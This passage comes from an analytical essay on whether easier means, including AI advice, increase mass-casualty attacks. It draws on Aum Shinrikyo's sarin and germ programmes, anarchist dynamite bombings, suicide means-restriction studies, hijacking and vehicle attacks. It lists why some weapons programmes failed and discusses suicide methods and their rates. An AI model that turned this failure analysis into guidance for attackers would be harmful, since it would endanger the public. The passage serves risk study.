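The wide freedom Japan gave religious organisations protected the group, as did the division of the police into separate forces that shared little information. Japan also had no law against making nerve gas, so officers needed evidence of some other crime. Danzig and colleagues call the police "remarkably lax," but think a factory as large as Aum's would be less likely to escape notice today.

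In the formula, the share of plots that escape detection (E) depends on the authorities as well as the plotters. The group repeatedly gave itself away, but the police did not connect the complaints, accidents and murders. Its freedom to continue is therefore poor evidence that a plot of this size is easy to hide.

The danger of exposure, even under careless policing, greatly limited what the group could do long before anyone was arrested for making weapons. In October 1990, police investigating a fraudulent land purchase arrested three of its leaders. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the group panicked, dismantled its laboratories and did no more biological work until 1992. It lost most of its sarin because of the newspaper reports of January 1995. Fear of discovery kept it from looking for the specialists it lacked. But the approaching police raid also prompted the subway attack.

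Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that making a bomb takes days, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. If so, neighbours, relatives and former members have the most time to notice signs of the most destructive projects.

### Could a good adviser have saved the programme?

The case can be read as reassuring, because Aum had land, money, staff and years in which the police mostly left it alone, and it still killed far fewer people than it wanted to. A month after the subway attack, two Americans with a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Bleek calls the failure of Aum's biological weapons work "over determined", meaning that if the group had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. He thinks that even with a deadly strain, the group would have struggled to grow it and then to spread it without infecting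 its own members.

The same mistakes can also be read as alarming, because many were so basic that a competent microbiologist or engineer would have noticed them, and the next group may have one. Aum also learned from some of its failures. It improved its equipment, replaced a truck that caught fire with one that worked, and moved from germs to chemicals. Nakagawa believed that the group would have been mass-producing sarin within a few years. Danzig and colleagues stress that the subway attack would have been much deadlier if Aum had kept its purer sarin or spread the gas more effectively. They compare society's position to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty.

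Which reading is right depends on what kind of mistakes they were.

| What went wrong | Could good advice have corrected it? |
|---|---|
| The group produced biological material in bulk without knowing whether it was dangerous | Probably, if the leaders had accepted the answer |
| A man trained on viruses ran a programme based on bacteria | In part: an adviser could have explained what he did not know, but he would still have needed practice |
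| Managers tried to jump from a laboratory to a factory | In part: an adviser could have warned them against it, but could not have given them experience of running a plant |
| Home-made equipment broke down | In part: better designs would have helped, but members still had to build and operate them |
| Senior members overruled people who knew more | Only if Asahara had trusted the adviser more than his own deputies |
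| Asahara set impossible deadlines and kept changing his mind | Probably not |
| Fear of the police interrupted the work | No |

The group did not always follow good advice when it had it. Murai ignored the engineer who correctly predicted the fire. When Tsuchiya objected in April 1994 to a colleague's method that made the sarin less pure, Murai scolded him. Several members suspected that the anthrax was harmless, but the group kept spraying it. In each case, the people who knew better had too little rank to be heard. An outside adviser would have had the same difficulty unless Asahara had consulted it himself, and he believed he received messages from God.

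An AI adviser might have solved one problem that a human adviser could not. The group couldn't ask outsiders whether Endo's claims were true without risking its secrecy, because any bacteriologist it consulted would have become a witness or a new member whom it had to trust. An AI system would have given Asahara's deputies a second opinion without another person learning of the plot, unless the company that ran the system noticed. A group that can get expert advice and keep its plans secret is more dangerous than Aum was, even if its members are no better at laboratory work.

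The alarming reading fits Aum's chemical work better than its biological work. Tsuchiya could already make sarin, and bad orders, poor management and the hurried last batch kept the death toll down. A more sensible leader with the same chemist might well have killed hundreds. Nobody in the biological work had the practical experience, so better advice would have removed some errors but left the group facing the next difficulty. The case therefore supports the view that skill is more than information, though mainly for biological weapons. For nerve gas, one able chemist supplied what the group needed in the laboratory. Such chemists are not rare, but Aum was unusual in having a leader who could persuade one to work for him.

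### The Islamic State's chemical weapons

The Islamic State had much less need to hide than Aum. When it captured Mosul in June 2014, it gained a university and its laboratories. According to the US military, it also had a specialist who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, until an air strike killed him in January 2015. The group used chlorine and crude mustard gas repeatedly in Iraq and Syria, and international investigators held it responsible for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Yet Leitenberg describes the reported casualties from its chemical weapons as very low, and the group is not known to have made a nerve agent, which Aum did with one young chemist.

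The Islamic State had territory and an experienced specialist, but these were evidently not enough to produce a weapon of mass killing. But it was fighting a war under bombardment, and its guns and car bombs worked well, so it had little reason to spend years on something better. Aum's weapons kept failing, but the group persisted because Asahara wanted them and nobody around him dared to say no.

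## Dynamite and the anarchist bombings

Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own weapons, and this caused most of its problems. From 1867, bombers could avoid those problems because factories made dynamite, a powerful explosive, and sold it to almost anyone. Dynamite is therefore one of the best historical tests of what happens when private individuals gain a means of killing that used to require an expert.

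The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel first worked with nitroglycerin, a liquid so unstable that an explosion killed his younger brother in 1864. In 1867 he patented dynamite, a solid that workers could carry and set off when they chose. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, calls it the first stable high explosive that people could detonate safely. Miners and railway builders wanted it at once, and rivals copied it until buyers could choose among as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict it because industry needed it so much. In Oregon, dynamite sold for 36 cents a pound. According to *the blast factory* (2023), which draws on an old Scientific American article, the United States used 326 million pounds of dynamite in 1923, or about three pounds per inhabitant.

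For a small bomb, dynamite brought both skill (S) and materials (M) in the formula close to one. Factory chemists had already done the difficult work, and hundreds of thousands of miners, quarrymen and farmers handled the product at work. Some contemporaries expected a catastrophe. Jensen (2009) notes in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* that writers of the time described dynamite in apocalyptic language much like the language physicists later used for the atomic bomb.

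### The Fenian campaign

Irish nationalists based in the United States, known as Fenians, were among the first to use dynamite in a long campaign. Between 1881 and 1885 they bombed barracks, railway stations, government offices and the London Underground, hoping to provoke a rebellion in Ireland. On one Saturday in January 1885 they bombed both the Tower of London and the Houses of Parliament.

The campaign frightened the public and injured about 100 people, but it killed very few. A bomb at a barracks in Salford killed a boy in January 1881, and three of the bombers blew themselves up under London Bridge in December 1884. The Fenians had killed more people with gunpowder in 1867, the year of Nobel's patent, when they tried to free a prisoner by blowing a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London and killed 12 people who lived nearby. The later bombers mostly targeted buildings and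 did not try to kill as many people as they could, so their low toll is weak evidence of what dynamite could do in a crowd.

### The anarchist attacks

Anarchists wanted to abolish the state, and some believed that a violent act would rouse the poor better than any pamphlet. They called this "propaganda by the deed". *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* quotes the Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero, who in 1880 listed the means of permanent revolt as the spoken and written word, the sword, dynamite and sometimes even the ballot.

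The bombings in western Europe were worst in the early 1890s. In March 1892 a French anarchist who called himself Ravachol bombed the Paris homes of two legal officials and killed nobody. In November 1893 Santiago Salvador threw two bombs into the audience from the upper seats of the Liceu opera house in Barcelona. One exploded and killed about 20 people. The next month Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the French parliament without killing anyone.

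Émile Henry bombed the Café Terminus in Paris in February 1894, a week after the French state executed Vaillant. He picked the café because it was full, and he told the court that he had struck at random because he did not regard the middle classes as innocent. Henry wanted to kill many people and had a good scientific education, but his bomb killed only one person.

| Attack | Deaths | Injured |
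|---|---|---|
| Liceu opera house, Barcelona, November 1893 | About 20 | Dozens |
| Café Terminus, Paris, February 1894 | 1 | About 20 |
| Royal wedding procession, Madrid, May 1906 | About 24 | More than 100 |
| Wall Street, New York, September 1920 | 33 | More than 200 |
| Diana theatre, Milan, March 1921 | 21 | 172 |

The figures for Wall Street and Milan are Jensen's, although he dates the Milan bomb to 1923. Other counts for Wall Street range from 30, in Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, to 40, in a Small Wars Journal review. The Wall Street bomb was a wagonload of dynamite and iron slugs left outside the offices of the bank J.P. Morgan. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, an Italian anarchist, but no one was ever convicted.

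Jensen calculates that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. That is an average of fewer than five deaths a year, and the attacks on the Barcelona opera house and the Madrid procession account for more than a quarter of them. He counts at least 93 more deaths and about 375 injuries in seven countries after 1914, excluding periods when Spain and Russia were in or near civil war. His totals include attacks with guns and daggers as well as bombs. For the later period he relied partly on a quick survey of newspapers, so he probably missed some cases.

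Deaths per bombing are harder to work out because few writers count both deaths and bombings, but a rough estimate is possible for the United States. Hammes, in a review of Cronin's *Power to the People*, reports that anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934. Jensen attributes 52 to 62 deaths to anarchist explosives between 1914 and 1920. In the two other famous cases, a bomb that union men planted at the Los Angeles Times in 1910 started a fire and killed 21 people, and at least 11 people died in the Haymarket bombing in Chicago in 1886, some of them from police gunfire. These add up to around 90 deaths, or fewer than one for every two bombings, and the Wall Street bombing accounts for more than a third of them. The sum omits a few smaller tolls, which would not change it much.

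These 216 bombings are also only part of the total. By 1908, according to the New York Times, Chicago alone had about one bombing a month. Many American bombers of the time were extortionists or gangsters who wanted to scare a shopkeeper or a rival. Cheap dynamite made bombing more common, but many of the new bombers did not want mass death.

### Russia

Russia's numbers are so large that they would dominate any combined total. Anna Geifman, a historian of Russian terrorism, estimates that terrorists killed or wounded 17,000 people in the Russian empire between 1901 and 1916, and that anarchists caused most of these casualties. Political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907 alone, and she estimates that anarchists killed at least half of them. If she is right, anarchists killed more than ten times as many people in Russia in those two years as Jensen counts for the rest of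 the world in 35 years.

Russian revolutionaries had long known about dynamite. The People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with hand-thrown bombs in 1881. But Jensen says that anarchist terrorism did not exist in Russia before the revolution of 1905, when the central government temporarily lost control of much of the country. Explosives were not new in 1906, but thousands of people were now ready to kill and the police could no longer stop them.

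Barcelona went through something similar between 1919 and 1923, when gunmen working for employers and gunmen working for the unions murdered more than 700 people. Presumably anarchists killed about half. Most victims died one or two at a time, so even these high totals came from many small attacks.

### Who the bombers were

Most of the attackers were poor. Kassel (2009), in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement*, describes them as social outsiders driven by poverty and psychological distress, and says many of the movement's leading thinkers disapproved of their violence. *No one is safe*, a chapter on the 1890s, says the violence was centred in France, where a generation of unemployed and angry young men read radical magazines.

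Jensen (2015), in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, found that radical emigrants had, with few exceptions, been radicals before they left, although governments liked to blame foreign agitators for corrupting naive immigrants. In his earlier article, he reports that about half of the Italian anarchists involved in violence had lived abroad, but at most two out of some two dozen had become anarchists after they left.

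These men could usually get a bomb to explode, but they were much worse at killing their targets. Anarchist explosives killed 52 to 62 people in the United States between 1914 and 1920, including eight anarchists whose own bombs went off early. In April 1919 followers of the Italian anarchist Luigi Galleani posted some 30 bombs to politicians, judges and officials. A New York post office held back 16 of the parcels for insufficient postage, and none of the intended victims died. In June the same network set off bombs in seven cities on one night, which took real organisation, but the explosions killed only a night watchman and one of the bombers.

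Many anarchist attackers did not use explosives. Jensen counts seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers whom anarchists or former anarchists assassinated between 1894 and 1912. The killers of President Carnot of France and Empress Elisabeth of Austria used blades. The other five, among them the killers of King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley, used handguns. A bomb was a poor way to kill one well-guarded person. The man who bombed the Madrid procession in 1906 was trying to kill King Alfonso XIII, but the king survived and some two dozen bystanders and soldiers died.

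### Johann Most's manual

Johann Most, a German anarchist who had moved to New York, tried to teach the skill directly. His *Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, published in German in 1885, covered explosives, poisons and incendiaries. He took most of it from public sources, according to an encyclopedia article about the book on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Ann Larabee, an English professor, begins her history of such books, *The Wrong Hands* (2015), with the Haymarket case. On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally in Chicago. The prosecutors never identified the thrower, but they put eight anarchists on trial, four of whom the state later hanged. The judge allowed Most's manual as evidence, as Lawfare explains in its summary of the book. According to the Times Higher Education review, the manual only had to be near the defendants to convict them.

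It is much harder to show that the manual helped anyone carry out an attack. It may have given some readers confidence, and one of the Haymarket defendants did make bombs. But a reader who wanted dynamite could buy it or steal it from a quarry, and anyone who had worked in a mine already knew how to use it. A later manual, which Galleani published in the United States, had a mistake in one formula, which he had to correct. Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help* remarks that Larabee is less interested in the manuals than in the panic they cause. That emphasis seems fair, since the manuals have always been easy to get and few of their owners ever bombed anything. The online manuals of recent decades have a similar record.

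### Did dynamite cause the wave?

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a terrorism scholar then at American University, argues that dynamite "set off the first global wave of modern terrorism." She bases her argument on a distinction between inventions that governments keep expensive and secret, such as nuclear weapons, and those sold openly, such as dynamite. Buyers find uses for the second kind that the inventor never intended. She expects violent groups to adopt an invention when it is cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. She thinks drones and some forms of AI now fit this description.

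Her best evidence is where the bombings took place. She and her research team collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and Hammes says the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. The attacks should have been more scattered if bombers could easily have made their own explosives or had been willing to carry them far. Hammes adds that spectacular bombings attracted people to anarchism, and some of them went on to carry out bombings themselves.

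The distances are less convincing than they look, because manufacturers built their factories near mines, railways and industrial cities, where there were also strikes, unemployed workers and newspapers. A circle with a radius of 150 miles also covers some 70,000 square miles, more than all of England. To know whether the factories mattered, we would need to compare the share of bombings inside these circles with the share of the population living there.

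Britain also fits Cronin's account poorly. It had many mines and one of the world's largest dynamite factories, in Scotland, but it largely escaped anarchist terrorism in the 1890s. Spain, which was much less industrial, suffered the bloodiest bombings. Cronin could reply that Britain had passed a strict explosives law in 1883 in response to the Fenians. Hammes reports that, in her account, such laws reduced bombings in Europe, while bombings continued in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite. But Jensen gives more weight to Britain's stable institutions, its police and its trade unions, which by 1900 had four times as many members as those in France.

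Attackers also bombed crowds before dynamite was invented. In 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini tried to kill Napoleon III with bombs that killed eight people and injured 142. Salvador later threw bombs of Orsini's design in the Barcelona opera house. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion of Cronin's book, the historian Randall Law objects that her scheme of successive waves leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the 19th century, waged by the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists in the American South with guns, ropes and fire. Law still considers her book the best widely available work on terrorism and technology, and he thinks its main argument does not depend on the waves.

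Other historians emphasise ideas, newspapers and the behaviour of governments. The Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane set out the idea of propaganda by the deed in 1857, as Cronin herself notes, ten years before dynamite was invented. Jennifer Spindel, another contributor to the roundtable, says Cronin does not explain why particular ideologies caught on when they did. The University of Stirling's *Bach Jensen*, a summary of one of Jensen's other articles, lists ideology, repression, economic trouble and dynamite as causes. Jensen himself thinks anarchist ideology mattered less than local traditions of violence and the misery of the period.

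Newspapers made scattered attacks by unconnected people look like one worldwide conspiracy, and some young men then wanted to join it. Cronin also gives newspapers a large role. Telegraph cables carried news of each explosion around the world, and mass-market papers reported the details at length.

Many of the attacks were responses to repression. Salvador said he was avenging an anarchist whom the Spanish army had shot a few weeks earlier. Henry attacked after Vaillant's execution, and President Carnot's killer struck after Carnot had refused to spare either man. King Umberto's assassin was avenging protesters whom soldiers had shot dead in Milan in 1898.

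Jensen's comparison of Italy and Spain is the best evidence that politics mattered more than the supply of dynamite. After 1900 the Italian statesman Giovanni Giolitti allowed unions and strikes, refused to pass special laws against anarchists and kept their attacks out of the headlines where he could. When a man shot at the king in 1912, Giolitti would not use the word "anarchist" and kept the attacker's picture out of most newspapers. Anarchist violence almost disappeared from Italy until after the First World War. Spain passed harsh laws, tortured prisoners and crushed strikes, and the bombings and assassinations continued. Dynamite was on sale in both countries throughout. But Italy also greatly improved its police intelligence after 1900, and it was richer and growing faster than Spain, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from Giolitti's restraint.

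Dynamite explains the form of the violence better than it explains the amount. A poor man acting alone could now attack a full theatre or café and sometimes escape, which would have been very hard with a dagger. Jensen credits anarchists with the first letter bombs, the first use of cars in terrorist attacks, and the start of random mass killing of civilians. But whether people attacked at all depended much more on where they lived and what their government was doing. This history supports Broekaert and Clarke's complaint that terrorism researchers too often assume a new technology must transform violence.

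### Bath, Michigan, 1927

Andrew Kehoe killed more people with explosives than any anarchist did in a single attack. He was a farmer in Bath, Michigan, who had studied electrical engineering and was known for being good with machines. He was treasurer of the local school board and hated the taxes that paid for the new school. He had lost an election for a township office in 1926 and was about to lose his farm.

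The board let Kehoe do repairs in the school, so his presence there didn't seem strange. He bought dynamite and a war-surplus explosive openly, as many farmers did to clear tree stumps, and hid them under the building over several months. He murdered his wife, and then on 18 May 1927 he blew up his farm. At about the same time, one wing of the school exploded during morning lessons. He then drove to the school in a truck full of explosives and scrap metal and detonated the explosives, killing himself, the school superintendent and several others. In all, 45 people died, including Kehoe, his wife and 38 children. Another 58 were injured.

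Searchers found that about 500 pounds of explosives under the other wing had failed to go off. If they had exploded, Kehoe might have killed most of the children in the school. He was patient and had electrical training, plenty of material and months to prepare, but his plan still only partly succeeded.

Jensen repeats the common claim that the Wall Street bombing was the deadliest act of terrorism in the United States before Oklahoma City in 1995. That is true only if one does not count the Bath bombing as terrorism, on the grounds that Kehoe's grievance was personal. The label makes no difference to the question of skill and intent. Kehoe was more dangerous than the anarchists because he combined intent with practical skill, patience and the trust of his neighbours.

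Most of what he had was common. The United States had more than six million farms in the 1920s, dynamite was an ordinary farm supply, and plenty of farmers could wire up an engine or a barn. If a lack of skill had been the main thing preventing such attacks, there should have been many more like this one once the skill became common. Scarce intent therefore explains the record of large bombings in the age of dynamite better than the skill filter does.

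The anarchists' low death toll is less reassuring about contagious disease, because even a well-placed load of dynamite could kill only the people near it. The deadliest attacks of the period killed a few dozen. Even a lucky bomber, or one like Kehoe, faced that limit.

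## Whether easier means bring more attacks or only different ones

Dynamite changed the form of political violence more than the amount, but one example doesn't show what usually happens when killing gets easier. People who would have done nothing may start to attack. People who would have attacked anyway may switch to the easier method, which researchers call substitution. Or they may keep their method and kill more people with it. In the formula, only new attackers raise A, the number of attacks per year. Substitution doesn't change A, and it changes the death toll only if the new method is more or less deadly than the old one.

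### A hundred people with intent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people intend to carry out an attack but differ in how long they would work on it. Seventy would give up before five weeks, 20 would last at least five weeks but less than ten, nine at least ten but less than 40, and one 40 or longer. An established method takes ten weeks and kills five people on average, while a deadlier one takes 40 weeks and kills 20. Each person uses the deadliest method they have the patience for.

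| | Attackers using the established method | Attackers using the deadlier method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 1 | 65 |
| The deadlier method now takes ten weeks | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| The deadlier method now takes five weeks | 0 | 30 | 600 |
| Neither gets easier, but the established method kills ten | 9 | 1 | 110 |

When the time needed for the deadlier method falls from 40 weeks to ten, nobody new attacks, because everyone willing to work for ten weeks was already attacking. Deaths still triple because nine existing attackers switch to the deadlier method, and someone who counted only attacks would miss the increase. When the time falls to five weeks, 20 people who would otherwise have done nothing also attack. These new attackers cause 400 of the 535 deaths added since the start, and the nine who switched cause the other 135.

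The result depends on what people want from a method. Most terrorist groups like weapons that are cheap and dependable, so they might keep the established method even if the deadlier one took no longer. The rarity of attacks with cars and knives, which take little effort, suggests that something other than effort may also hold back many of the 90 who do nothing at the start. If so, they would still do nothing even if a method took only an afternoon.

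### Coal gas in British homes

The best-known evidence on substitution comes from suicide. Until the 1960s, the gas in most British kitchens came from coal and contained a lot of poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers then switched to less toxic gas, and finally to natural gas, because of cost. Since nobody was trying to prevent suicide, the change is a good natural experiment in means restriction, the policy of making a method of killing harder to obtain.

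Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the 1963 total, or about 2,290 deaths, and for almost none by 1975. Suicides by other methods rose by only about 260, from about 3,430 to about 3,690. Even if all 260 people would otherwise have used gas, only about one in nine potential gas suicides had switched to another method.

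Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and in both sexes as the carbon monoxide content fell. He thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. But he found that suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Unemployment may explain part of that rise. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that between 1955 and 1980 suicides by methods other than gas rose and fell with the unemployment rate (a correlation of 0.88).

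Other estimates allow for more switching. A review of such studies, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, includes an estimate that suicides by other methods in England and Wales rose to 1.28 times their earlier rate. Applied to the 1963 figures, that would mean about two in five had switched. In Scotland, gas suicides fell from 4.21 to 0.21 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but the overall rate fell only from 9.10 to 8.16, so other methods made up about three quarters of the difference. In a follow-up article in *Crime as Opportunity*, Clark and Mayhew (1989) considered whether suicide was rising in Scotland and the Netherlands anyway, which would have hidden the benefit of safer gas. Either way, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* overstates the British decline by saying there was no compensating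 rise in other methods.

Later evidence mostly supports the view that many people do not switch methods. *An Urgent Need* reports that suicide in Sri Lanka fell by half after the government withdrew the most toxic pesticides, with no matching rise in other methods. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) combined 20 reviews covering 179 studies and found that several kinds of restriction work, including pesticide bans and barriers on bridges. However, they rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

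AI would make a method easier, so the more relevant evidence comes from periods when new methods of suicide appeared. Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, studied three periods in which deaths from a new source of gas rose quickly. The table gives the changes they reported in deaths per 100,000 men.

| Period | New method | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal gas, England and Wales, 1919–1935 | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
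| Car exhaust, England and Wales, 1975–1992 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Another gas, Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |

If suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, about one in eight of the additional coal gas deaths in the first period replaced a death by another method, as did about one in four in the second, and the rest were people who would have lived. But other methods rarely stay level. Among women in England and Wales, suicide by other methods halved between 1975 and 1992 while deaths from car exhaust barely rose, so something other than a switch to car exhaust clearly contributed to the fall. In Taiwan, suicide had been increasing since 1992, and a recession coincided with the new method. Thomas and colleagues could not tell how many of the deaths there were additional.

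### Why murder may differ

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* reports that people in a suicidal crisis often do not switch methods, because the crisis tends to be short and many will consider only one method. If that method is not at hand, the crisis may pass before they find another. Coal gas was always available in the kitchen, nonviolent and already paid for.

The intent to carry out an attack lasts longer than a suicidal crisis. A plot can survive weeks of delay, and members of a group can encourage one another and look for alternatives. We should therefore expect plotters to switch methods more often than suicidal people do. But a mass killer needs victims within reach as well as a weapon, has to get past anyone who might stop him, and usually expects death or prison. Making the weapon easier to get removes only one of these obstacles, so it should bring in fewer new people than an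 easier method of suicide does.

Killers who act on impulse are closer to the suicide case. Someone who grabs a gun after losing a job might have calmed down if there had been no gun in the house. But such a person is unlikely to spend months being coached by an AI.

Clarke and Mayhew concluded more generally from the coal gas case that blocking opportunities can prevent even deeply motivated acts without driving people to alternatives. Hijacking is a way to test that claim on people who meant to harm or threaten others.

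### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in early 1973, after years of frequent hijackings. There were 11 hijackings of mainly American aircraft from 1973 to 1976, and the economist William Landes later calculated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more without screening.

Landes did not study what the would-be hijackers did instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that tracks several kinds of attack together and can show whether a fall in one accompanies a rise in another. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but led to more assassinations and more hostage-taking of other kinds. A University of Alabama article about Enders's work, *For Terrorists, It's All About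 Resources*, describes this as one-for-one substitution.

Enders and Sandler's theory treats terrorists like shoppers with a fixed budget, who buy less of whatever has gone up in price. For example, stronger security at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, and those attacks usually hurt nobody, but assassinations of staff outside the embassies increased. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), they advise governments to make sure that the attacks they leave easy are less harmful than the ones they block. They also estimate that deadly incidents rose by about eight a quarter after metal detectors were introduced.

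That last estimate is shaky. In a second model from the same paper, the rise is up to 14 incidents a quarter, if detectors caused all of it. A third model, which fits the data better than the one behind the lower figure, does not include metal detectors. International terrorism was growing in the 1970s for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison can easily attribute part of that growth to the detectors.

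CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies. On average, airport security was followed by about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent tests. Public Safety Canada, in its own summary of the review, notes that almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures exist.

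*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), a later study, raises a different problem for the idea that hijackers switched to other attacks. It separated hijackers with terrorist aims from the rest, many of whom wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom. The new controls reduced hijackings by the others but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. If terrorists did not give up hijacking, it is hard to see their other attacks as a replacement for it.

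The two findings may be compatible, since the studies used different data and there were so few terrorist hijackings that a modest fall could have gone undetected. But the result for ordinary hijackers makes sense. A man who wanted to get to Havana gained nothing by kidnapping a diplomat, so he had no substitute once hijacking was no longer an option. A group that wanted attention or the release of prisoners could turn to many other kinds of attack.

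### Bomb ingredients

Governments have also tried to keep bomb ingredients away from attackers. In Northern Ireland the authorities restricted the stronger kinds of fertiliser and some other chemicals in the early 1970s. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) adapted and went on making fertiliser bombs for more than 20 years, including the truck bombs that wrecked parts of the City of London in 1992 and 1993. Deaths in the conflict fell from about 480 in 1972 to about 110 in 1977, but the army, the police and the IRA all changed their methods in those years, so nobody can say how much the fertiliser rules contributed. The IRA had workshops, experienced bomb-makers and supporters across the border, which made it the kind of group most able to get around the rules.

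The United States did much less. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which used fertiliser, Congress took until 2007 to order controls on its sale. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but had still not enforced them more than a decade later. Yet no truck bomb has since killed large numbers of people in the country. Suppliers watched for odd purchases and the FBI encouraged them to report any, so would-be bombers faced some risk. They could also buy guns, which take far less work than bombs. But if many people had wanted to repeat Oklahoma City, such loose controls would probably not have stopped all of them.

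The European Union restricted sales of several chemicals to the public from 2014 and tightened the rules in 2021. Bombers still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, in Brussels in 2016 and in Manchester in 2017. Many later attackers used knives and vehicles. The rules may have caused this switch, and if so they probably saved lives, since a knife usually kills fewer people than a bomb. But over the same years the Islamic State was losing its territory and its trained men, and it had begun telling supporters to use whatever they had. No country kept the old rules for comparison, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

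Many of Europe's recent attackers have had few resources. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* counts 45 attacks in ten member states in 2025, including those police foiled. Most attacks and plots involved people acting alone or in small cells they had formed themselves, using fairly simple methods.

### Printed guns

3D printing is a more recent case of a technology that makes a weapon easier to get. In 2013 an American group published plans for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Designers later produced more reliable printed guns, some meant for countries with strict gun laws.

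Buying a gun in the United States has usually been easier than printing one, so printing mostly helps people who can't pass a background check or want a gun without a serial number. Police say the man who shot the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 used a partly printed pistol. He might have been able to get another gun.

Europe is the better test, because ordinary guns are harder to get there. In October 2019 a far-right extremist attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some with printed parts. He wanted to show that improvised weapons worked. His guns jammed repeatedly and the synagogue's locked door held, but he killed two people outside. Earlier that year, the attacker he was imitating had killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, with guns he had bought. The locked door accounts for much of the difference in deaths,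 but the guns clearly mattered too.

Police in several European countries have since arrested extremists who were printing guns, yet no one has carried out a massacre there with a fully printed weapon, even though the plans have been free for years and the printers are cheap. Either printing a gun still takes more skill and patience than it seems, or few people who want to kill a crowd think it worth the trouble. Rebels in Myanmar, who were fighting a war without enough weapons, have used these guns the most.

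### Vehicle attacks and imitation

Vehicle attacks are a counterexample to the idea that easier methods lead to more attacks. Driving a car or truck into a crowd did not get easier in the 2010s, but attackers began to do it much more often.

An al-Qaeda magazine suggested driving vehicles into crowds in 2010, with little effect in the West. In September 2014 a spokesman for the Islamic State told supporters to run people over if they had no better weapon. Palestinian attackers began using cars more often in Jerusalem and the West Bank that autumn, and two drivers hit pedestrians in France that December. On 14 July 2016, a man drove a truck through a holiday crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Over the next 14 months, attackers drove vehicles into people in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona.

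The method also spread to people who hated the Islamic State. In 2017 a man drove a van at Muslims near a London mosque, and a white supremacist drove a car into demonstrators in Charlottesville, Virginia. In Toronto in 2018 a man who blamed women for rejecting him killed ten people with a van. These attackers had no organisation in common, but all could have seen news reports of earlier attacks.

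News of an attack seems to have persuaded people when six years of written suggestions had not. The Nice attack showed that a man with no training could kill more people than most bombers do. But the Islamic State was at its most popular in these years, and attacks with knives and guns also increased. Some of the drivers would probably have attacked in another way if nobody had thought of using a vehicle. Others may have needed an example to act at all, and we can't tell how many.

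The evidence for imitation is more precise for hijackings. The sociologist Robert Holden studied attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972, separating hijackers who wanted transport from those who wanted money. According to Dugan and colleagues, he found that each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, half of them within about 60 days, and each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two. Failed attempts had no such effect. Dugan and colleagues also found, in worldwide data, that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes but not after a cluster of failures.

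Holden's numbers imply a threshold success rate, above which a wave of attacks keeps growing. If each success leads to two more attempts, the threshold is one half. Transport hijackings led to only 0.75 more attempts per success, so a wave of them would die out even if every attempt succeeded. A small improvement in the success rate can therefore matter a great deal when it pushes a method past that threshold. If AI helped more plots succeed, some of the damage would come from imitators who never used it.

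So the first successful attack with a new kind of weapon could change how many people try it, as Bostrom feared. The hijackers' example is also somewhat reassuring, because people copied what had worked. Very few chemical or biological attacks have killed many people, so attackers have had little to copy so far.

### Cybercrime and fake sexual images

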